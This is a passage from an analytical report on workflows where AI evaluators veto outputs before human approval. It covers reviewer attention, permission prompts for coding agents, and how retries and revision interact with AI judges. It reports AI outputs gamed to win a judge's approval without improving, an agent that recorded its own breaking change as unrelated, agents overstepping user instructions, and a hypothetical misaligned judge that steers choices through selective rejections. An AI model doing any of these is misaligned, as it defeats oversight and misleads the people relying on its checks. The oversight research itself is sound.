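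| 10% | 8,750 | 200 | 113 |
| 5% | 9,125 | 100 | 119 |
| 1% | 9,425 | 20 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 9,492 | 2 | 125 |

At a 1% defect rate, most of the time saved comes from rejecting sound outputs, so little of it is a real saving. A more accurate evaluator doesn't help either, because at the 5% rate even a perfect one would reject only the 500 defective outputs and save the approver 125 hours.

The veto therefore cuts the number of defective outputs approved from 150 to 30, but it saves people little reading. A person working alone finds a defect in about one output in 29. After the veto, that falls to one in 130, and long runs of sound work can dull a reader's attention. Nearly all the time an AI evaluator could save would come from letting it approve outputs. If its passes were final, people would read at most the 875 rejections.

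### Whether AI findings make reading faster

A veto-only workflow can still save time if the evaluator's comments help people read the passed outputs faster. Comments can direct a reader to the risky part of a document, but they also give the reader more to check. In the running example, a slowdown of 9.6% per reading would cancel the time saving.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that reviewing had become a bottleneck. Before Anthropic introduced its comment-only reviewer, 16% of code changes received substantive review comments, compared with 54% afterwards. The tool found something to report in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those shorter than 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

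These figures come from the company that sells the product. They suggest that reviews now catch more problems, but they don't show that people read faster. The announcement's average of 20 minutes per review is the tool's running time, and Anthropic published no figure for human reading time. If output triples while reviewers' hours stay the same, the time available for each change falls from, say, 15 minutes to five.

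Anthropic put the price of a review at $15 to $25, so reviewing 10,000 outputs would cost $150,000 to $250,000. In the running example, which saves 219 hours, that is about $690 to $1,140 per hour saved, far more than most reviewers earn. It is also about $1,250 to $2,100 for each of the 120 defects prevented, which could be well worth paying in a payment system.

Direct measurements of reading time are mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a favourable experiment with over 200 engineers, in which an AI assistant cut the average duration of a code review by 23%. If each reading in the running example became 23% shorter, people would need about 1,760 hours, 30% less than without the AI. But review duration can include waiting, and a reader can also finish sooner by reading less carefully.

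*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 that found the opposite effect. Reviewers who were shown AI-written code responding to their comments spent 6.7% longer looking at each change (the figure in the results table; the text gives 5.5%), because they felt responsible for checking that code too. When Meta collapsed the suggestions so that reviewers saw them only on request, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The trial tested fixes suggested by an older model, not verdicts, but reviewers who have to check an evaluator's remarks could slow down in the same way.

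Reviewers may also receive more work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 open-source software maintainers who had adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who had not. Humans kept the final decision. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more proposed changes, slightly more than enough to cancel the saving in the running example. Submissions by people jumped in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions by automated accounts kept growing. Copilot's review was associated with slightly faster acceptance of people's changes and slower acceptance of automated accounts' changes. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, so some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

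In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers said AI review improved speed and quality, yet those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that AI review fails to help, because teams already struggling may be more likely to adopt it. An organisation can test this on its own work, as Meta did, by hiding the evaluator's comments on a random share of outputs and timing both groups.

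### A company that produced more than it could review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed, and the company reached it ten months later. The total number of code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

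| Share of code changes that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because volume had tripled, that implies roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. This suggests that each person can carefully review only a fairly fixed number of changes, although a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add.

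Changes the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than similar changes by the same developer. This is elapsed time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank sooner because it sent fewer changes through that kind of review.

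The company saw no obvious drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to submit a bug fix after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so other firms may see a smaller surge.

### Choices when reviewers run out of time

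Suppose the organisation in the running example has only 1,000 hours for reading, which is enough for 4,000 of the 9,125 outputs that the AI passes. The table assumes that reviewers stay equally careful, that defects are equally common in all the passed outputs, and that exactly 4,000 of those outputs are high-stakes.

| Response | Outputs read | Defective outputs approved | Sound outputs refused | Outputs left waiting |
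|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the staff to read everything | 9,125 | 30 | 475 | 0 |
| Read only the high-stakes outputs | 4,000 | 69, of which 13 high-stakes | 475 | 0 |
| Read a random sample | 4,000 | 69 | 475 | 0 |
| Queue the rest | 4,000 | 13 | 475 | 5,125 |
| Let the rest expire as refused | 4,000 | 13 | 5,544 | 0 |
| Treat every pass as an approval | 0 | 100 | 475 | 0 |

**Reading only the high-stakes outputs** lets through as many defects as reading a random sample, but 56 of the 69 defects do little harm. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) supports this approach because having people read every line limits output to what they can read. However, nobody catches an output that the organisation has wrongly sorted as low-stakes. The low-stakes outputs also go ahead on the AI evaluator's judgement alone, so the organisation has given it authority to approve them.

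*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that sorts code changes in this way. RADAR excludes certain sensitive code and scores each remaining change by its likelihood of causing an incident. By default, it considers only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest risk scores. A language model then reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything in it is safe. Anything that fails a check goes to a person. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

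Those rates are reassuring, but RADAR selects changes that were likely to be safe anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that its review is as good as a person's. Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. After RADAR approves a change from an automated source, it waits for a set period in which a person can still reject the change.

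Reading a random sample shows how well the evaluator is working. In 4,000 readings, people would find about 31 defects. Since they catch 70% of defects, this implies that 1.1% of the passed outputs are defective. But sampling doesn't stop defects in the outputs that nobody read. To protect against those, the organisation can hold each batch until people have read a sample of it, then have them read the rest if they find too many defects. This somewhat delays even the good batches.

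**A queue** keeps the rule intact but delays outputs. If a similar batch arrived every month, 30,750 outputs would be waiting after six months, and a new one would wait more than seven months. Adams and colleagues saw thousands of changes awaiting review in some large groups at Meta. A queue works for a temporary rush, but not when outputs always arrive faster than people can read them.

**Letting unread outputs expire** also follows the rule, because nothing goes ahead without a person's approval. Compared with releasing the 5,125 unread outputs, it stops 56 defective outputs and refuses 5,069 sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least about 90 times as harmful as a false rejection. It suits requests that people can easily make again, though every renewed request gives the approver more to read.

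If every pass counts as an approval, no human reads the outputs the evaluator passes. Reading them would have stopped 70 defects, at about 33 hours of reviewer time per defect. An organisation has good reason to skip this reading if it expects a typical defect to do less damage than 33 hours of a reviewer's time is worth. In high-stakes work, a defect usually does more damage than that.

### How a pass becomes an approval without a decision

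Some organisations openly give up human review. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others can end up with almost no human review even though their written policy still requires a person to approve everything.

Reviewers may keep approving outputs they have no time to read properly. If they have 1,000 hours to approve all 9,125 outputs the evaluator passed, they have about six and a half minutes for each, less than half the time a proper reading takes. A person is still recorded as approving every output, but for many of them the evaluator did the only real check.

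A software setting can have the same effect. If GitHub is set to count Copilot's approvals, a rule requiring one approval doesn't guarantee that a person has approved the change. Anthropic advises its customers to require approval from a designated code owner, make sure every owner is a person, and keep owners' login details away from AI agents.

Thresholds can also loosen over time. Meta once relaxed RADAR's limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the share of eligible changes that RADAR approved reached about 60%. Meta did this deliberately and watched the incident rate, but a team that is behind schedule might loosen a limit several times without anyone deciding how much work should go ahead unread.

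Human review doesn't inevitably decline. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of the software projects that received changes from AI agents in May 2025 accepted all of them without review, but only 13% did so by February 2026. These figures don't measure how thorough the reviews were.

An organisation can look for the drift by comparing approvals with working hours. At 15 minutes per output, a reviewer who does nothing else can approve at most 32 in an eight-hour day. If one person approves 100 a day, that person isn't reading most of the work.

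## Why human approvers accept what the AI has passed without checking

Even an approver with enough time may check less carefully once an AI has filtered the work. The filter leaves fewer defects, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People also tend to trust a machine when it flags no problems. These tendencies could push the approver's catch rate well below the 70% assumed in the running example.

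### Rare defects are easier to miss

In the running example, 5% of submitted outputs are defective, but among those the AI passes to the human, only 1.1% are defective. People miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the figure for rare tools as 2% of pictures, not 1%. The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

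Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during ordinary work, more than twice the share missed in the session. The images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference, although the test session may also have sharpened the radiologists' attention.

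*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, but had no consistent effect on how well they could tell a target from a harmless item. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

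A simple model of this shift shows what it could do to an approver. Suppose that the approver forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks and rejects those above a cut-off, k. Impressions of sound outputs follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of defective outputs follow the same curve centred on d, so a larger d means that the approver can tell the two apart more easily. If q is the defect rate among the outputs that the approver reads, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

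k = d/2 + (1/d) × ln((1 − q)R / qA)

An approver who rejects 70% of defective outputs and 5% of sound ones has d ≈ 2.17 and k ≈ 1.64. (The human in the running example never rejects sound work, which isn't possible in this model.) When q, the share of outputs that are defective, falls from 5% to 1.1%, the odds that an output is sound rise from 19 to about 90, and the best cut-off rises by ln(90/19)/d, or about 0.72. At the new cut-off, the approver rejects 42% of defective outputs and 0.9% of sound ones.

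The approver in this model is as diligent and skilled as before, and has weighed the same consequences of error against a lower chance of a defect. Whether the result is a mistake depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. The starting cut-off is the best one only if a false acceptance is about 5.6 times as bad. If it is 20 times as bad, the best cut-off for the filtered outputs would still catch 65% of the defects, and an approver who catches 42% is too lenient.

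The model is only a guide, because the experiments mostly compared rates of 2% to 5% with rates near 50%, a much larger change than the one in the running example. People seem to miss very rare items most often. In a game where players searched for illegal items, they spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Those frequencies are for each kind of item, so if an AI evaluator catches nearly every forged signature, the human approver may see so few that they stop looking for them and miss one that gets through.

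Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "nothing there" and give that answer too quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses to drifting attention.

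Hasty answers are probably only part of the explanation. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for rare letters. The students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked directly at the target. An "undo" button would help an approver who noticed a defect just after clicking "approve", but not one who never read the paragraph containing it.

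Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder cases. An approver who seldom sees a seriously misleading press release might start objecting to mildly enthusiastic ones. The risk of missed defects is therefore probably greater for clear-cut faults, such as a wrong account number, than for matters of degree.

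### Trusting a machine that has raised no objection

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the machine's mistaken advice. A veto-only evaluator can cause an omission error when it passes a defective output, and a commission error when a person upholds a false rejection without checking.

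According to Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. Tan also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. A pass with a confidently worded list of completed checks could therefore make an approver less careful, even though the list would help someone who used it to verify the work.

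The rarity of bad outputs affects approvers even if they don't know that an AI has filtered their work, but automation bias affects only those who know. An organisation could measure automation bias by giving two groups of approvers the same filtered outputs and telling only one group about the filter.

Trusting an evaluator does the most harm when it misses many defects. The lenient judge of student feedback described earlier would pass 375 of the 500 defective outputs in the running example. An approver who trusted its passes and caught only 40% of those defects would approve 225, compared with the 150 that a careful human would approve without AI. A green tick looks the same to the approver whether the evaluator catches 25% of defects or 80%.

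### How much the human still decides

Suppose that the rarity of defects and trust in the AI together lower the human's catch rate in the running example from 70% to 40%. The AI still passes 100 defective outputs, but the human now approves 60 of them instead of 30. That is still fewer than the 150 that a careful human working alone would approve. But the veto prevents only 90 false acceptances, so to justify it, a false acceptance must do about 5.3 times as much harm as a false rejection, up from about 4. The 2,281 hours of human review also stop only 40 defects instead of 70, or one every 57 hours instead of every 33.

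The human's formal power hasn't changed, but the AI's pass now settles more cases. De facto approval measures this as the share of outputs that would be accepted or rejected just the same if the AI's pass were final.

| Human's catch rate | Passed outputs the human refuses | De facto approval, all passed outputs | De facto approval, defective passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 98.9% | 0% |
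| 70% | 70 | 99.2% | 30% |
| 40% | 40 | 99.6% | 60% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The rate at which human approvers accept all outputs the AI has passed is almost useless as a warning sign that they aren't checking, because even a perfect approver would accept the 98.9% that are right. The rate is informative only for defective outputs, where it can range from 0% to 100%. An organisation can estimate it there by deliberately inserting defects.

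### Permission prompts for coding agents

Software developers who use AI coding agents make this kind of decision many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

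A 97% approval rate doesn't show that people approve without reading, because most commands are harmless. It is more telling that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks each action.

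| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. A veto-only workflow depends on how many of the classifier's misses the testers catch. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers blocked only six, or 5%. If the two had made errors independently, the testers would have blocked about 16. Adding these testers as final approvers would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

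Habit probably contributed to this result, since testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Automation bias played no part because the testers never saw the classifier's verdicts.

Professional developers protecting their own files might do better than paid testers in a practice environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because users get more from a coding agent that interrupts them less. Its data from real use are weaker evidence for the same result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

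Anthropic responded by letting a classifier decide instead of the user. In "auto mode", the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

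This arrangement is a form of clearance, the opposite of veto-only authority. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, where it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

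Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if the reviewer is careful, because a developer who blocks one dangerous command in seven adds very little protection, even for high-stakes changes.

### Symbolic oversight in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem with less control over their workload. In a June 2026 Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI often provides more reassurance than protection. They blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints, and note that in many poorer countries clinicians have too many patients to monitor an AI continuously. They also argue that a single reviewer who looks at one case at a time cannot detect harm that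 falls mainly on particular groups of patients. Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reproduces the Viewpoint's summary and some extracts in *Who's really in the loop?*

One article argues that hospitals and developers should bear more of the legal responsibility, and that communities should have the power to suspend harmful systems. It does not measure how often doctors approve AI output without checking it. But making institutions liable would address a real problem, because a hospital that can blame the doctor who signed has little reason to give that doctor more time to check the output.

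Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises another 2026 commentary, which lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Anthropic's testers had the authority and ability to block every command, but still approved most of the dangerous ones. The four conditions are probably necessary, but approvers who have them all can still miss rare defects.

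### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Psychologists have tried many ways to help people find rare targets. Becker and colleagues review the main attempts:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Make people wait before they answer | The effect remained |
| Show people which areas they haven't looked at | Searches were no more thorough |
| Film people as they search | Detection improved overall, but the effect remained |
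| Have two people search | Mixed results |
| Ask which item looks most like the target | The effect disappeared, but people must pick something every time |
| Ask that, then ask whether the item is the target | The effect returned |
| Add known targets and give feedback on them | People found more of the real targets |

Seeding defects and giving reviewers feedback on them is the best-supported remedy. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for rare letters among similar ones. The researchers added extra targets to the normal sequence and told students after each one whether they had found it. In the eye-tracking experiment, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. Another experiment suggests that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

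The benefit was limited to the kind of target that had been added. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the added screens contained only Ts, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. An organisation that seeds only arithmetic errors should therefore not expect its approvers to find more false citations. The most useful seeds are probably defects that have got past the AI evaluator, since those are the ones the human needs to catch. The organisation can run each candidate through the evaluator and discard any that it rejects.

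In the running example, adding 375 seeded defects to the 9,125 passed outputs would bring the defect rate back to 5%. Reading the seeded defects would take about 94 hours. If this raised the human's catch rate from 40% back to 70%, it would stop 30 more real defects, at about three hours of reading each. That increase is optimistic, because Becker and colleagues added a much higher proportion, one target for every three real screens, and gained less than eight percentage points. The organisation also has to make sure that seeded defects the approver misses never go into use.

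Airports have long done something similar, using scanners that project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and notify screeners immediately when they find one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. But in simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding targets did not improve detection over having two people read each case, although that is a demanding comparison.

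Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people received feedback after every item. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback only on the seeded defects avoids this problem.

**Hiding the AI's verdict** requires the organisation to send the approver the rejected outputs too, unmarked, while keeping the AI's veto in force. Otherwise, the approver knows that anything in the queue has passed. With the rejected outputs included, the approver in the running example would read all 10,000 outputs, which takes another 219 hours. The defect rate in the queue would return to 5%, so this remedy addresses the rarity of defects as well as misplaced trust. It would also reveal some false rejections.

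The evidence for hiding the AI's verdicts from approvers until they have decided is indirect. People accept AI recommendations, right or wrong, more readily when they come with explanations, which is a reason to let approvers form their own judgement first. The approver can record a decision, then read the AI's comments, and change an approval to a refusal if the comments reveal something new. But approvers would still know that an AI was checking the work, so some complacency might remain.

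**Requiring written reasons** for approvals, like requiring them for overrides, helps only if the reasons are specific. An organisation can ask which part of the output looks most doubtful, because the approver has to read the output to answer. But approvers may still accept an error they have pointed to. In the experiments in the table, people found rare targets well when they only had to point to the most suspicious item, but went back to missing them when they also had to decide whether that item was a target. Having a second person make that decision might help, though none of these experiments tested this.

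The decline that Anthropic observed during long sessions is a reason to limit how much each person approves. However, its testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable. It may be better to ask for fewer, larger decisions. Users who almost never refused a command rejected 39% of plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to understand and its mistakes affect the whole task. But people also reject plans because they want something different, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. An agent can also run a harmful command while following a plan that a person read carefully and had good reason to approve.

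## What repeated rejection does to the work that gets through

An author whose output the AI evaluator rejects can often revise it and submit it again. In the running example, a defective output has a 20% chance of getting past the evaluator. If it has the same chance on every later try, and revising it never removes the defect, the probability that it passes within T tries is

1 − 0.8ᵀ

For five tries this is 67%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general formula for AI systems that retry until a check accepts the result.

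The table applies these assumptions to the 10,000 outputs. Authors resubmit every rejected output until it passes or they run out of tries. The human reads each output that passes and catches 70% of the defects.

| Tries allowed | Defective outputs that reach the human | Defective outputs approved | Sound outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 475 |
| 2 | 180 | 54 | 24 |
| 3 | 244 | 73 | 1 |
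| 5 | 336 | 101 | 0 |
| 10 | 446 | 134 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 500 | 150 | 0 |

The first retry recovers 451 sound outputs and lets through 24 more defective ones, which is worthwhile unless a false acceptance is more than about 19 times as harmful as a false rejection. Later retries recover almost no sound outputs but keep letting through defective ones. With unlimited retries, the human approves 150 defective outputs, as many as without the AI.

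The calculation assumes that the evaluator's verdicts are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verdicts on the same candidate are not independent, and an evaluator that always gave the same text the same verdict would keep rejecting an unchanged output forever. Most evaluators probably fall between full independence and full consistency. In the kind of model Han uses, if verdicts on the same defect had a correlation of 0.3, 48% of defective outputs would pass within five tries instead of 67%.

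The assumption that revision never removes the defect is pessimistic. Suppose instead that the author discards each rejected draft and starts again, with the same 5% chance of a defect every time. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), the probability that the accepted draft is defective is then

(chance that a try is defective and accepted) / (chance that a try is accepted)

In the running example this is 0.01 / 0.9125, or 1.1%, however many tries the author needs. Retrying is dangerous when the same defect persists across drafts, for instance because the author has misread a regulation.

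Passing on the fifth try is much weaker evidence than passing five checks. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer several times and taking the majority verdict, which can make the check more reliable, from proposing new answers until one passes, which is a search.

### Revising until the judge stops objecting

An author who reads the judge's objections can fix the defect or learn to avoid the objection without fixing it. In one of the production systems Wahi describes, an AI optimiser rewrote the instructions for a model that reviews contract clauses, and a judge checked whether the model's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser's edits made the model begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model became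 no better at identifying faulty clauses.

The outputs a judge accepts overlap with the sound ones but don't match them exactly, so revising an output until the judge stops objecting ensures only that the judge accepts it, not that it is sound. If rewording the output satisfies the judge with less effort than fixing the actual problem, the author will tend to reword it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect in training. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school maths problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. On a separate test, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge's approval caused the gap to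 widen.

Giving several judges a veto did not solve the problem. After the training, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Zhou then trained the model against all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in the training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

Selection without any training had a similar effect. For each of 120 programming problems, Zhou generated 16 programs and used the judge to select one. The judge accepted about 88% of the selected programs, compared with 47% when there was only one candidate. The share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. An author who repeatedly submits new versions gives the judge the same kind of choice.

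Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less room to exploit the judge. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap after training was 9 to 13 percentage points instead of 74. The judges were also small models, and the strongest current models may be harder to fool.

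Judges' feedback can also lead to real improvement. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), one round of revision guided by a judge raised the average score from an independent grader in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The grader was another language model, so it may share some of the judge's preferences.

A human expert's marks are a better test. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had AI agents revise patent drafts over four rounds. One agent's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with a judge's feedback, compared with 6.33 without it. A patent attorney separately scored 22 drafts. The judge's marks for figures followed the attorney's closely (a correlation of 0.83), but its marks for the strength of the patent claims did not (0.10). Overall, the judge scored the drafts 1.85 points higher than the attorney.

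The low correlation for claims may partly reflect how similar the marks were, since the judge and the attorney differed by only 0.32 points on average. But a revising agent would be trying to gain those small differences, and a draft whose claims score gradually rises may seem no stronger to the attorney.

### When revision spoils sound work

A rejection can also make correct work worse. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes the AI company's experiment, in which one agent fixed a software bug, a second reviewed the code, and a third revised it in response to the comments. In one case, Claude Opus corrected how a web browser reads colour values, and its code passed every test. The reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. The revising agent, Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which broke an existing test.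 Sonnet recorded the failure as unrelated to its changes.

Imbue then took 15 tasks on which the first agent's code already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight of them, asking for tests in six and raising possible errors in two. After revision, one of the eight solutions no longer passed.

More detailed comments led Sonnet to change more code. It changed an average of 46 lines with full comments and 19 with short summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9. On one task, the full comments led Sonnet to change 113 lines across eight files, and the code went from passing 16 of 17 tests to eight. With the summary, it changed four lines and the code still passed 16.

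Imbue eliminated the worst failures by letting the revising agent skip any issue it was not confident of fixing. A veto removes that option, because the work can't proceed until the evaluator stops objecting. An organisation that lets an AI evaluator block work should therefore let authors contest an objection instead of complying with it. The average test score across Imbue's tasks did not change significantly, and the comments led to real fixes on some tasks, so this kind of damage may be uncommon.

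Repeated revision can make work worse even without the reviewer's comments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted pictures of tables into web code, then revised each result seven times using a judge's feedback. Of 476 financial tables, 41.6% ended up less accurate than the first version and 23.9% more accurate. Kim also ran a control that replaced the judge's comments with a general request for improvement. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, accuracy fell by about the same amount in each. On a second set of 272 tables from varied documents, the gains and losses cancelled out.

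Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a condition for when revision helps overall. Let m be the share of correctly rejected outputs that revision mends, and b the share of wrongly rejected outputs that it breaks. With defect rate q, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, revision reduces the number of defective outputs when

qcm > (1 − q)fb

In the running example, this means 400m must exceed 475b. If revision fixes 75% of the defective outputs, it does more good than harm as long as it breaks fewer than 63% of the sound ones. At a 1% defect rate, that limit falls to 12%. Revision broke about the same share in Imbue's test, one output in eight, but one failure is too few to establish a rate. Dastidar estimated the 75% from a few spreadsheet tasks on a system built by Leni, the company that ran the evaluation, so other systems may fix fewer.

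### What a misaligned judge could do with only a veto

A misaligned judge is one that favours outcomes its operators would not want. If it has only a veto, it can't approve a defective output, but it can choose not to reject one whose defect it favours. The human is then the only check on that kind of defect.

An AI judge can also reject selectively. Suppose five suppliers submit proposals. A manager would accept A, B or C, in that order of preference, and would refuse D and E. A judge that prefers C can reject A and B, leaving C as the manager's best remaining choice. It can't get D approved, because the manager would still refuse it. In general, the judge can bring about any outcome that the human would accept. A deadline gives the judge more power, because a manager who must choose today may accept the last proposal left.

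A veto never makes the system more permissive about any single output, but it can still affect which of several outputs gets through. Each rejection may cite a real fault, since most proposals have one, so checking the rejections one at a time would miss the pattern. The manager would have to check whether C has the same faults that the judge cited against A and B.

Resubmission extends this influence. The judge can keep rejecting drafts until it gets one it prefers, and it comments on what the author should change. It can therefore shape a document without being able to write or approve any of it. Zhou and Wahi studied judges that make mistakes, and neither tested judges with aims of their own. A judge with no such aims could still narrow the options in a similar way if it prefers text resembling its own.

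If people can see the rejected alternatives and override the judge, they regain some of the choice they lost. Reviewing a random sample of rejected work helps too, though a reviewer who reads each item separately may not notice that the judge has favoured one side.

### Limiting the number of tries

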